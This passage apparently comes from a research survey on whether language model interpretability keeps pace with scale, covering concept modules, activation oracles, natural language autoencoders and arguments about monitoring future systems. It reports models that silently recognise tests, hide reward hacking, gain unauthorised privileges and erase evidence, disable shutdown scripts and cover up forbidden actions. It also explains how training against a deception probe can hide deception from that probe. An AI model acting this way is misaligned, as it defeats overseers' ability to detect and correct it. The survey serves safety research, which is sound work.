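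To get labels, the company had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a second model to label the full training text. Its largest model, Steerling-8B, was trained on this text to predict words and detect the labelled concepts at the same time. Other training terms make u reconstruct what k leaves out and discourage the two from carrying the same information.

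Four measures track whether the module works as intended:

- *Detection error* is the module's error in recognising which labelled concepts a passage contains.
- *Overlap* is the statistical dependence between k and u, where lower is better. Madsen and colleagues call this disentanglement.
- *Concept contribution* is the share of a token's score that comes from k and u, as opposed to ε, ignoring signs.
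- *Alignment* is a rating from 1 to 5 of how well the words that a concept's vector promotes match its name. The judge is the same language model that tagged the original passages.

Concept contribution is easy to misread because it includes unknown concepts. Suppose known concepts, which have human names, add 3 to the score for "Paris", unknown concepts add 5, and the residual adds 2. Concept contribution is then 0.8, but known concepts supply only 30% of the score.

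The residual also means that the module doesn't strictly force predictions through concepts, since the three parts always add up to the original vector. The module as described earlier in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had no residual in the vector used for prediction. When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. They kept it but switched it off at random during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

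### How the four measures change with size

Madsen and colleagues trained models with 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters, not counting the concept module. Some were autoregressive, predicting one token after another as most chatbots do. Others were diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens and can do so in any order within a block. They fitted each measure m to a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters P and training tokens D:

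m(P, D) = e ± (A P^(−α) + B D^(−β)),

where e is the value that m approaches as both grow, and the other letters are fitted constants. All four measures improved with scale. Detection error and overlap depended mainly on the number of parameters, alignment mainly on the number of tokens, and concept contribution on both. A developer with a fixed computing budget therefore can't optimise all four at once. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that a larger vector has more room to keep concepts apart, while more data clarifies what each one means.

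The report describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the four computing budgets for the concept models span only a 31-fold range, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest budget, so it is a demanding test of the formulas, but it is only one model. The table compares its results with two forecasts from the smaller diffusion models, one using total compute alone and the other using the formula above.

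| Measure | Better if | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection error | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Guide Labs highlights that Steerling-8B's known and unknown concepts overlapped less than the compute-only forecast predicted. But the formula with separate terms, which fitted the small models better, predicted much less overlap than Steerling-8B had. After the model was trained to follow instructions, its overlap was worse than either forecast. Overlap had also risen sharply in the last third of pretraining, which had not happened in the company's smaller trial runs. Small models were therefore a poor guide to how well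 the two kinds of concepts would stay separate.

The fixed list of concepts may explain part of the improvement with size. The module makes up about 89% of all parameters in the smallest model and about 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models have to learn a vocabulary far too big for them. Larger models can learn the same vocabulary more easily, just as a fixed set of probes is more accurate on larger models. The improvement doesn't show that the list covers as large a share of the concepts in a larger model. Even the far larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet missed many rare concepts.

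Giving a concept a readable label also doesn't guarantee that it can be used to steer the model. When Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the pretrained Steerling-8B's activations, roughly a third of the concepts they tested never activated at any strength they tried. They had to train the model further to respond to steering. Afterwards, steering scored 1.15 out of 2 for expressing a concept in fluent text, about the same as asking the pretrained model for the concept in a prompt (1.16).

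### What the concept module costs

Adding the module did not slow the improvement from extra compute. In autoregressive models, each doubling of compute lowered the loss by about 4.7% with the module and 4.1% without it. The difference probably exaggerates the benefit of size, because the oversized vocabulary hurts the smallest models most. Still, the module's share of the parameters falls as models grow, and Madsen and colleagues estimate that it would be under 1% at frontier scale. Its relative overhead therefore appears to fall with size, whereas SoLU's original penalty grew.

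Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five such models, so the relative gap widened from about 11% to 26%. These comparisons mix the effect of the module with differences in data, compute and model type. Comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model without the module would isolate the module's effect on scores.

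### Using these methods on frontier models

The gains in both sets of results come from constraints that ordinary frontier models were trained without, so neither set implies that those models become easier to read with size. To get these gains, a developer would have to train a new model or connect a readable one to the existing system.

Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models with sparse weights, or to fully interpret existing frontier models with their method. Steerling-8B's pretraining took 320 GPUs about 21 days. If a weight-sparse model of similar capability needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, training it on the same GPUs would take between 6 and 57 years. Gao and colleagues instead hope to build sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns in their circuits that also occur in larger systems.

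Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that convert activations between the two at each layer. When they edited the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the edit to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. To limit the compute needed for a frontier model, they suggest training the sparse model only on an important narrow area, such as deception. The sparse model could then miss deception that didn't resemble its training examples.

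Guide Labs' module would take little compute to run at frontier scale, but it explains much less. It shows which concepts contributed to the final score, not how the layers below produced those concepts. In the Dallas example, it might show that a concept for Texan cities raised the score for "Austin", but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. A concept can also carry information its name leaves out. For example, a "sports" concept can encode a person's gender.

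A developer would need to label trillions of tokens before pretraining, and would need a much longer list of concepts to cover rare ones. Frontier models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Guide Labs stopped at supervised instruction training, where overlap had already risen, and has not tested whether the concepts keep their meanings under reinforcement learning.

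## Using models to explain models

Guide Labs could name a model's concepts in advance because it trained the model itself. For existing models, someone has to interpret whatever training produced, and there are too many parts for people to do this one at a time. Spending five minutes on each of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take one person about 1,400 working years. Researchers therefore use language models to explain the parts. Language models should get better at this as they improve, but their explanations are useful only if someone can check them.

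The most established method uses an explainer model to label one neuron or latent at a time. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, gives the explainer ten documents that activate a latent and ten that don't. Researchers check the labels by using them to predict activations, as Bills and colleagues did, or by experiment, as Goodfire does. Two newer kinds of model take an activation as input and describe what it contains.

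### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one for each of four subject models by fine-tuning a copy of the subject. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this positive sentiment?", and a placeholder token for each activation. Early in the oracle's computation, its own activation h at the placeholder becomes

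h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|,

where v is the activation to be read. The scaling makes v as long as h, so activations from different layers have comparable influence. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), yes/no questions about a text, and predictions of the tokens just before or after an activation. The third kind needs no labels.

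Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on knowledge that appeared nowhere in the prompt. In one test, they used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, models had learned facts about fictional people, and the prompt gave only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from about 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35%. The oracles were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so they do generalise, but most of their answers on these two tests were wrong.

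They also rarely express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the public Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made up details when pressed. The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle reading the tokens just before a model answered A or B could barely predict the choice (AUROC 0.55). Many apparent successes came from text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from an activation and answers from that.

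Extra training can even make an oracle worse at naming concepts. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles fine-tuned on a concept became unable to name it, usually with no loss of confidence, although a linear probe could still find the concept inside the oracle. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers to reduce vague or made-up answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts whether it is right, so researchers can instead sample several answers and keep only those that agree.

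### Turning activations into text and back

Oracles answer only the questions that researchers think to ask. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a reader that needs no question. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, resembles an SAE with English text in place of the list of latents. It consists of two modified copies of the subject model. Each round of training has four steps:

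1. The subject model processes some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers. They scale h to length 1.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces a vector ĥ.
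4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations with a small error |h − ĥ|². The reconstructor learns directly from the same error.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the reconstruction error used for SAEs. This objective does not require readable text, and in early experiments some verbalizers began producing gibberish while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. They also penalized the verbalizer for moving far from the style of those summaries. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the two copies were probably not using a hidden code.

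Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They tested the NLAs on five tasks with known answers, in which a grader used the explanations to infer facts about the text or the model's behaviour. Scores rose during training on all three models, though sometimes only a little. The Opus 4.6 NLA, for example, improved from 83% to 86% on classification questions. It did best on four of the five tasks despite having the lowest FVE. However, the three NLAs had different training budgets, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison of model sizes.

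### What the explanations revealed about Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The user's supposed native language appeared in the explanations long before the model switched to it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This suggested a fault in the training data, and the researchers later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

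In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations indicated that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this account.

The explanations also suggested that the model often recognised tests without saying so. The researchers used the NLA to generate explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript, and counted the transcript as test-aware if any explanation referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure also fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic.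 But in one test the measure missed awareness that the model had openly expressed, so it can't give the true rate of test awareness.

For a test with a known answer, they used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it did so. AI agents equipped with an NLA could identify the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, but SAEs did not help. The hidden motive appeared in the output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, but not in that of one trained two thirds of the way through.

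Anthropic has kept using the method. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence, and that explanations of its activations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the subject model was reading. One explanation of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend looking for themes and confirming them by other means.

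Better reconstruction doesn't solve the problem of false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat during training, even though removing them from an explanation hurt reconstruction less than removing true claims, so training should have reduced them. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that false claims increased as reconstruction improved. A wrong detail can still help the reconstructor if it points to roughly the right region of activation space.

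Using a language model to check claims during training can help, but only if it is done briefly. Bazzani and Mossing substantially reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy for the last 50 rounds of training. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged.

### What labelling everything would cost

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a price for labelling. Boltz-1 predicts the structures of biological molecules, and having a language model judge 141 of its latents cost $28.76, or 20.4 cents each. The total cost is then

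cost = number of neurons or latents × $0.204.

| What someone labels | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in Gemma 3 270M | 37,000 | $7,500 |
| Neurons in Gemma 3 27B | 1.3 million | $270,000 |
| Live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary | 12 million | $2.4 million |
| Live latents needed for concepts mentioned once in a billion tokens | 1 billion | $200 million |

Gemma 3's neuron count grows more slowly than its parameter count, so labelling neurons gets cheaper relative to a model's size. If this trend continued, a model with a trillion parameters would have about 22 million neurons, which would cost about $4.4 million to label. Dictionaries scale worse, because keeping reconstruction error constant over a 100-fold increase in parameters takes about 1,000 times as many latents, by the earlier rough estimate from Pythia. That would raise the cost of labelling them from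 about $420 to $430,000.

The unit price could easily be off by a factor of ten, since it comes from one small sample in an unusual model. Keeping only latents that reappear across separately trained dictionaries cut the price to about 2 cents per latent. But this yielded only 9 interpretable latents, compared with 17 from judging the whole sample, and the extra dictionaries also cost money. Descriptions tested by experiment, like Goodfire's, would probably cost more than 20 cents each.

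The computation needed to read activations with an NLA, by contrast, depends on how much text researchers want to examine. An explanation is about 500 tokens long and the verbalizer is as large as the subject, so explaining one token takes about as much computation as the subject needs to write 500, whatever the subject's size. At $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus in mid-2026, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would cost $125. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over as many as 256 tokens and explaining the average. This worked for fabrications that stretched over many tokens, but it diluted the signal from a secret word that was readable mainly at a single token.

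Training a reader is a smaller obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model in 10 GPU-hours, and one for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 GPU-hours on newer chips. The reinforcement learning for a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on Gemma 3 27B took about 576 GPU-hours. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its subject model, with little loss in fraction of variance explained (FVE), so a developer does not need to train a new one for every small update.

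### Whether readers keep pace with their subjects

A reader usually starts as a copy of its subject, so it begins with the same knowledge and vocabulary, however capable the subject is. The best evidence on whether explanations also improve as subjects become more capable comes from four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Lek and colleagues scored all four in the same way. The behaviour column shows how well a judge could predict from the explanation whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

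| Subject model | Facts about the text | Model's behaviour | Claims the text doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 82.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.4% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 84.1% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 65.1% | 76.4% |

The larger Gemma reader beat the smaller one on every measure, but the Llama reader, which explains the largest model, was by far the worst at predicting behaviour. Training details matter about as much as size. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLA for Gemma 3 12B, unsupported claims fell to 77.8%, nearly as low as in the released reader for the 27B model. Nobody has yet compared readers trained the same way for several sizes of model in one family.

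Tests also become less informative as the subject model gets stronger. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about a text's author, such as their native language. It guessed better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself, so the explanations revealed something that the model could not report. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so a reader has little to add. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* makes a related criticism, that readers can pass the field's older benchmarks without access to the subject's internals.

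Explanation length may also become a limit. If larger models represent more features at each token, a 500-token description will cover a smaller share of them. Opus 4.6's lower FVE is consistent with this, but it could also be due to a smaller training budget relative to the model's size.

### Who understands the explanation

A person can read an NLA explanation in a minute but may have no way of knowing whether it is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. For example, an explanation might say that an activation occurs around words like "sorry" and shows the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Someone could replace the second part with a false account of the model's purpose and get nearly the same score, as long as the new wording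 pointed to a similar activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence of a different kind from an experiment in which Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which shows that the activation influences the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that this doesn't show the activation is a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions would respond to the edit in the same way.

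A more demanding test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in a new situation. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve its predictions. The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

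These results suggest treating automated explanations as leads to be checked. People understood the Russian case once they found the faulty data and could see why it would produce the behaviour. A database of 22 million machine-written labels, checked only by another machine, would be useful for finding things, but no person would have confirmed its entries. Checking the grader by hand doesn't confirm the explanations either. Two of the NLA researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time. This shows that the grader can detect when an explanation mentions a test, but not that the model suspected one.

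Explanations are hardest to confirm in the cases that worry auditors most, because researchers can verify a hidden motive they planted themselves but have no known answer to check against in a released model. A verbalizer copied from a deceptive model might also share some of its faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer could still be honest, because its training rewards it for describing the activation fully. They also accept that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, it might be unable to describe the trigger for a hidden behaviour that a simple probe could detect.

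## Arguments from these trends to future systems

Auditors cannot check their interpretations of the systems that worry them most against known answers, so any claim about interpreting future models is an extrapolation from models that researchers have already studied. Optimists and pessimists draw opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Both combine a trend with further assumptions, which usually have less support than the trend.

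### Access to every parameter

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave one of the simplest hopeful arguments in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, an essay that disputes their view, summarises the central claim, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People are already remarkably good at instilling values in other people.
2. Developers can also read and change every weight in a network, which nobody can do with a brain.
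3. This access makes more powerful methods of control possible.
4. AI should therefore be easier to control than people are.

Access to a network's parameters doesn't depend on its size. Training already uses this access to calculate how each parameter affects the error and adjust them all, without anyone having to understand the result. Belrose has said the argument applies to any system that developers align this way, even if it doesn't resemble a language model.

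But training improves only what the developer measures. If reviewers reward convincing lies, training will make the model a better liar, even when the developer has access to every parameter. To use that access against hidden deception, the developer needs to know which activations represent it, so the argument still depends on interpretability.

The conclusion also matters less for safety than it seems to. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) treats the dispute over whether networks are "black boxes" or "white boxes" as minor. Byrnes's larger objection is that competition and poor coordination between developers could lead to an AI takeover even if AI were technically easy to control.

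### Amodei's race

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that interpretability has recently advanced quickly and, with enough investment, could become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI. But AI is also advancing quickly, and may become very advanced before interpretability is ready. To help interpretability mature in time, Amodei proposes measures including more research and rules that require companies to disclose their safety practices.

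In the essay, Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei separately bet that within 5 to 10 years it would work like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035, so even the earliest scan would arrive more than two years after the end of 2027. Amodei suggested that export controls on chips could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. That would nearly cover the shortest delay but only a small part of the longest, about nine years. He stressed that interpretability doesn't have to be finished in time to be useful, because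 each advance helps to diagnose some problems.

Amodei's evidence for rapid progress was that researchers could now identify millions of concepts in a model and trace some of its steps, neither of which they could do a year earlier. But he put the number of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet at over 30 million, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts and that bigger models were more complicated still. If so, the features found were at most about 3% of the total. Researchers could find more concepts every year and still fall behind if each new model adds more than they find.

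### Automated study of neurons

Cammarata is hopeful for a different reason. If a network's neurons are already readable, researchers can examine them directly instead of building a dictionary and worrying about what it misses. They can also have AI agents run very large numbers of experiments on the neurons. Agents improve as models do, so this work could speed up as the systems it studies improve, and be ready in time to help with alignment.

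Labelling the neurons of even a trillion-parameter model might cost only a few million dollars, which supports this view. The step from labelling neurons to explaining behaviour is weaker. Researchers at Transluce, whose neuron descriptions Arora and colleagues had used, replied that readable neurons were not enough to explain complex behaviour.

By a rough projection, a dense model with a trillion parameters would need about 3 million neurons for each token if the growth rate that inneratom-ai measured in Gemma 3 continued. That is 11 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model needs. Narrow questions would still have short answers, but auditors often ask broad ones, such as whether the model is pursuing a hidden aim over thousands of tokens. To answer these, agents would have to find the relevant neurons, combine them into an explanation and test it. Better agents might manage this, but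 they could fail even if the neurons are readable.

### Why reading might not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, was much more pessimistic in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that if a developer reads a network and finds that it is planning something dangerous, the developer has a reason not to run it but still lacks a safe one, and a less careful competitor may soon build its own. He also argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly reduces those thoughts and partly makes them harder to detect.

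Reading a model's internals can help developers fix a problem as well as give them a reason to stop. For example, explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations helped researchers find the faulty training data that made it switch into Russian, and developers can correct such data. The argument that reading only gives a reason to stop is stronger for a dangerous aim with no identifiable source, because finding the aim wouldn't show developers how to remove it.

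Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the internals of models, no longer thinks interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful systems (Nanda, 2025, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*). He is optimistic that it can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). He expects no current line of research to give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he still thinks that helping with the systems that come before it would justify the investment.

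He proposes combining several methods instead. Developers could fine-tune a model to be more forthcoming, give it misleading beliefs, or set traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions. Interpretability would add evidence from inside the model to these tests of its behaviour.

### Two laboratories change their aims

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from a safety problem, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

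Their main example is a pre-release test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt suggesting a test and one suggesting a real conversation. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little about how Sonnet recognised tests, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. The subtracted direction might also have carried some concept related to misbehaviour, so that removing it caused the bad behaviour, but Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened.

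Scale is one of the team's reasons, but not the main one. Nanda and colleagues wrote that most techniques work poorly on today's important behaviours, which involve large models, complex environments, AI agents and long chains of written reasoning. The last three concern how people use a model rather than its size. They were also disappointed with progress on complete explanations. Sparse autoencoders left a significant error that showed "no signs of going away", and other parts of a network compensated when researchers disabled one, which made experiments hard to interpret. They saw no signs that models designed to be readable would become efficient enough for frontier systems, although Guide Labs has since estimated a small overhead for its more limited concept module.

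Better models were also a reason to change course. They behave in ways that earlier models did not, such as recognising when they are being tested, so researchers can now study these problems directly. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but performed worse than linear probes and simple steering when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

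The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's position as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda's team is more cautious in its own post, where it doesn't rule out success with more time and investment, and presents complete reverse engineering as one bet among several. In the comments, one critic argued that choosing projects by their expected impact steers researchers away from fundamental discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the uses of their theories before inventing them. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should do fundamental work, and say members of their team disagree about how much.

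Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team historically aimed to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Researchers will monitor models for misbehaviour that doesn't appear in their outputs, look for the causes of unwanted behaviour, and continue some basic science.

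Lindsey gives growing capability as one reason Anthropic wants monitors that read activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also cites incidents of AI misbehavior. In 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in truly real-world conditions. Lindsey reports that AI systems have since directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

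The two teams reached similar aims, but partly for opposite reasons. DeepMind's researchers had found that reading a model's written reasoning was surprisingly effective. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, they read its reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. It always complied once the prompt said that shutdown came first. Anthropic now expects written reasoning to become less useful, which makes activations more important. These changes of aim show that two of the best-resourced teams stopped relying on having a complete account of how a network works in time, but not that larger networks are intrinsically harder to read.

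### How far the measurements reach

Most of the trends come from models much smaller than the largest current systems. The last column shows how many times larger a trillion-parameter model is than the largest model measured.

| Trend as models grow | Source | Sizes measured | Distance to a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of safety probes falls | Wu and Wei | 0.5B to 72B | 14× |
| Share of neurons that recur across models falls | Dravid and colleagues | 100M to 30B | 33× |
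| Neurons needed per token rise | inneratom-ai | 270M to 27B (Gemma 3) | 37× |
| Dictionary error outside the dominant direction rises | Delisle and Tan | 70M to 6.9B (Pythia) | 145× |

The favourable trend for probes was measured on models closer in size to frontier systems than the unfavourable trends for complete explanations were. Gao and colleagues did extend their dictionary work to GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. Cammarata reports readable neurons in models with trillions of parameters, though this result relies partly on personal judgement. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models with up to a trillion parameters, and their results correlate more closely with capability than with size.

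Extrapolation is risky because future systems may differ from the models studied in training method as well as scale. A smooth trend across Wu and Wei's base models shows what happens when developers add parameters and text, but it gives much less information about a system trained for months to solve problems by trial and error.

### Training on problems beyond human skill

Reinforcement learning on problems too hard for people could give a language model concepts that nobody has named, as self-play did for AlphaZero in chess. The published trends could continue through such training and still mislead, because a probe for false statements might keep improving on facts that people know while the model relied increasingly on concepts that no probe detects. Even a familiar concept such as truth can be hard to label. If the model can determine whether a difficult theorem or a chemical prediction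 is correct but people cannot, researchers have to train the probe on easier statements and hope that it still tracks truth on the hard ones.

Researchers can study this problem on current models. To simulate overseeing a superhuman system, Nanda and colleagues suggest that researchers not read the model's outputs themselves and only show them to a weaker model. Researchers could test a truth probe similarly, by training it on statements that a weak model understands and testing it on statements that only a stronger model gets right. If the probe's accuracy fell as the gap between the two models grew, the trend from ordinary test sets would be a poor guide to superhuman systems.

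Future systems could also be designed differently. Nanda and colleagues expect that, if dangerous AI arrives soon, it will look fairly similar to current language models. They also consider it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, but think it is too early to study this productively because nobody knows what such models will look like. Henry points out that researchers would also need different tools if models stopped representing concepts as directions.

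### Training against the monitor

All the probe results in the table describe models that developers had not trained against the probe. Suppose a developer adds a penalty whenever a deception probe gives a high score:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ(w·x + b).

The bracketed term is the probe's score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can lower the penalty by making the model deceive less often, or by shifting the activation away from w without reducing the deception. If the model stores the same information in other directions, it continues to deceive but the probe no longer detects it.

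Deception may be easier to hide in larger models that have been trained against a detector. Boxo and colleagues found more usable directions for deception in a larger model than in a smaller one, so a penalty on one direction would leave many others. Without such training, the same redundancy makes deception easy to find.

How strong the pressure is depends on how the developer uses the probe. When a penalty passes directly through the activations, as in the formula, training gets exact information about how to change them. It gets much less when the probe is used only to choose which answers need closer review. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their probe this second way, and undetected deception fell as their models grew, though the lies in their tests were easy to detect. The failure Yudkowsky warns about is therefore a real risk but not inevitable.

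Even without a training penalty, a developer who keeps changing the training data until a monitor stops raising alarms is also selecting for models that the monitor can't read. One safeguard is to keep some monitors out of every training decision and use them only for the final audit. This works only once per model, because if the developer acts on the result and tests again, the audit becomes part of the selection.

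### A complete account or a few good signals

The hopeful and doubtful arguments are often about different uses of interpretability. Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising that it was being tested required one useful direction, and an investigator who asks why a model hid an error may need only a few. Certifying that a model has no dangerous aim requires confidence that researchers have not missed one.

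An invented audit shows the difference. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden harmful aim, and the audit wrongly raises an alarm for 1% of harmless ones. If p is the share of models with the aim, d the share of those that the audit catches and f the false alarm rate, then

P(aim | clean result) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

| Share of harmful aims the audit catches | Chance of a harmful aim after an alarm | Chance after a clean result |
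|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 0.1% |

An audit's alarm is strong evidence of misalignment even if the audit misses half the cases, but a clean result is reassuring only if the audit catches nearly all of them. Researchers can measure the catch rate for aims they planted, but not for undiscovered aims that arose in training. This is the reasoning behind Nanda's claim that failing to find misalignment tells researchers little.

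A monitor that checks a model's actions during use gets more chances to catch a problem than a single audit. If it catches only 20% of harmful actions and its misses are independent, it will catch at least one of ten actions 89% of the time. But misses often share a cause. If a monitor relies on a latent for deception that does not activate on one type of lie, because another latent has absorbed it, ten lies of that type are no easier to catch than one. Adding a second monitor helps only if it fails in different cases.

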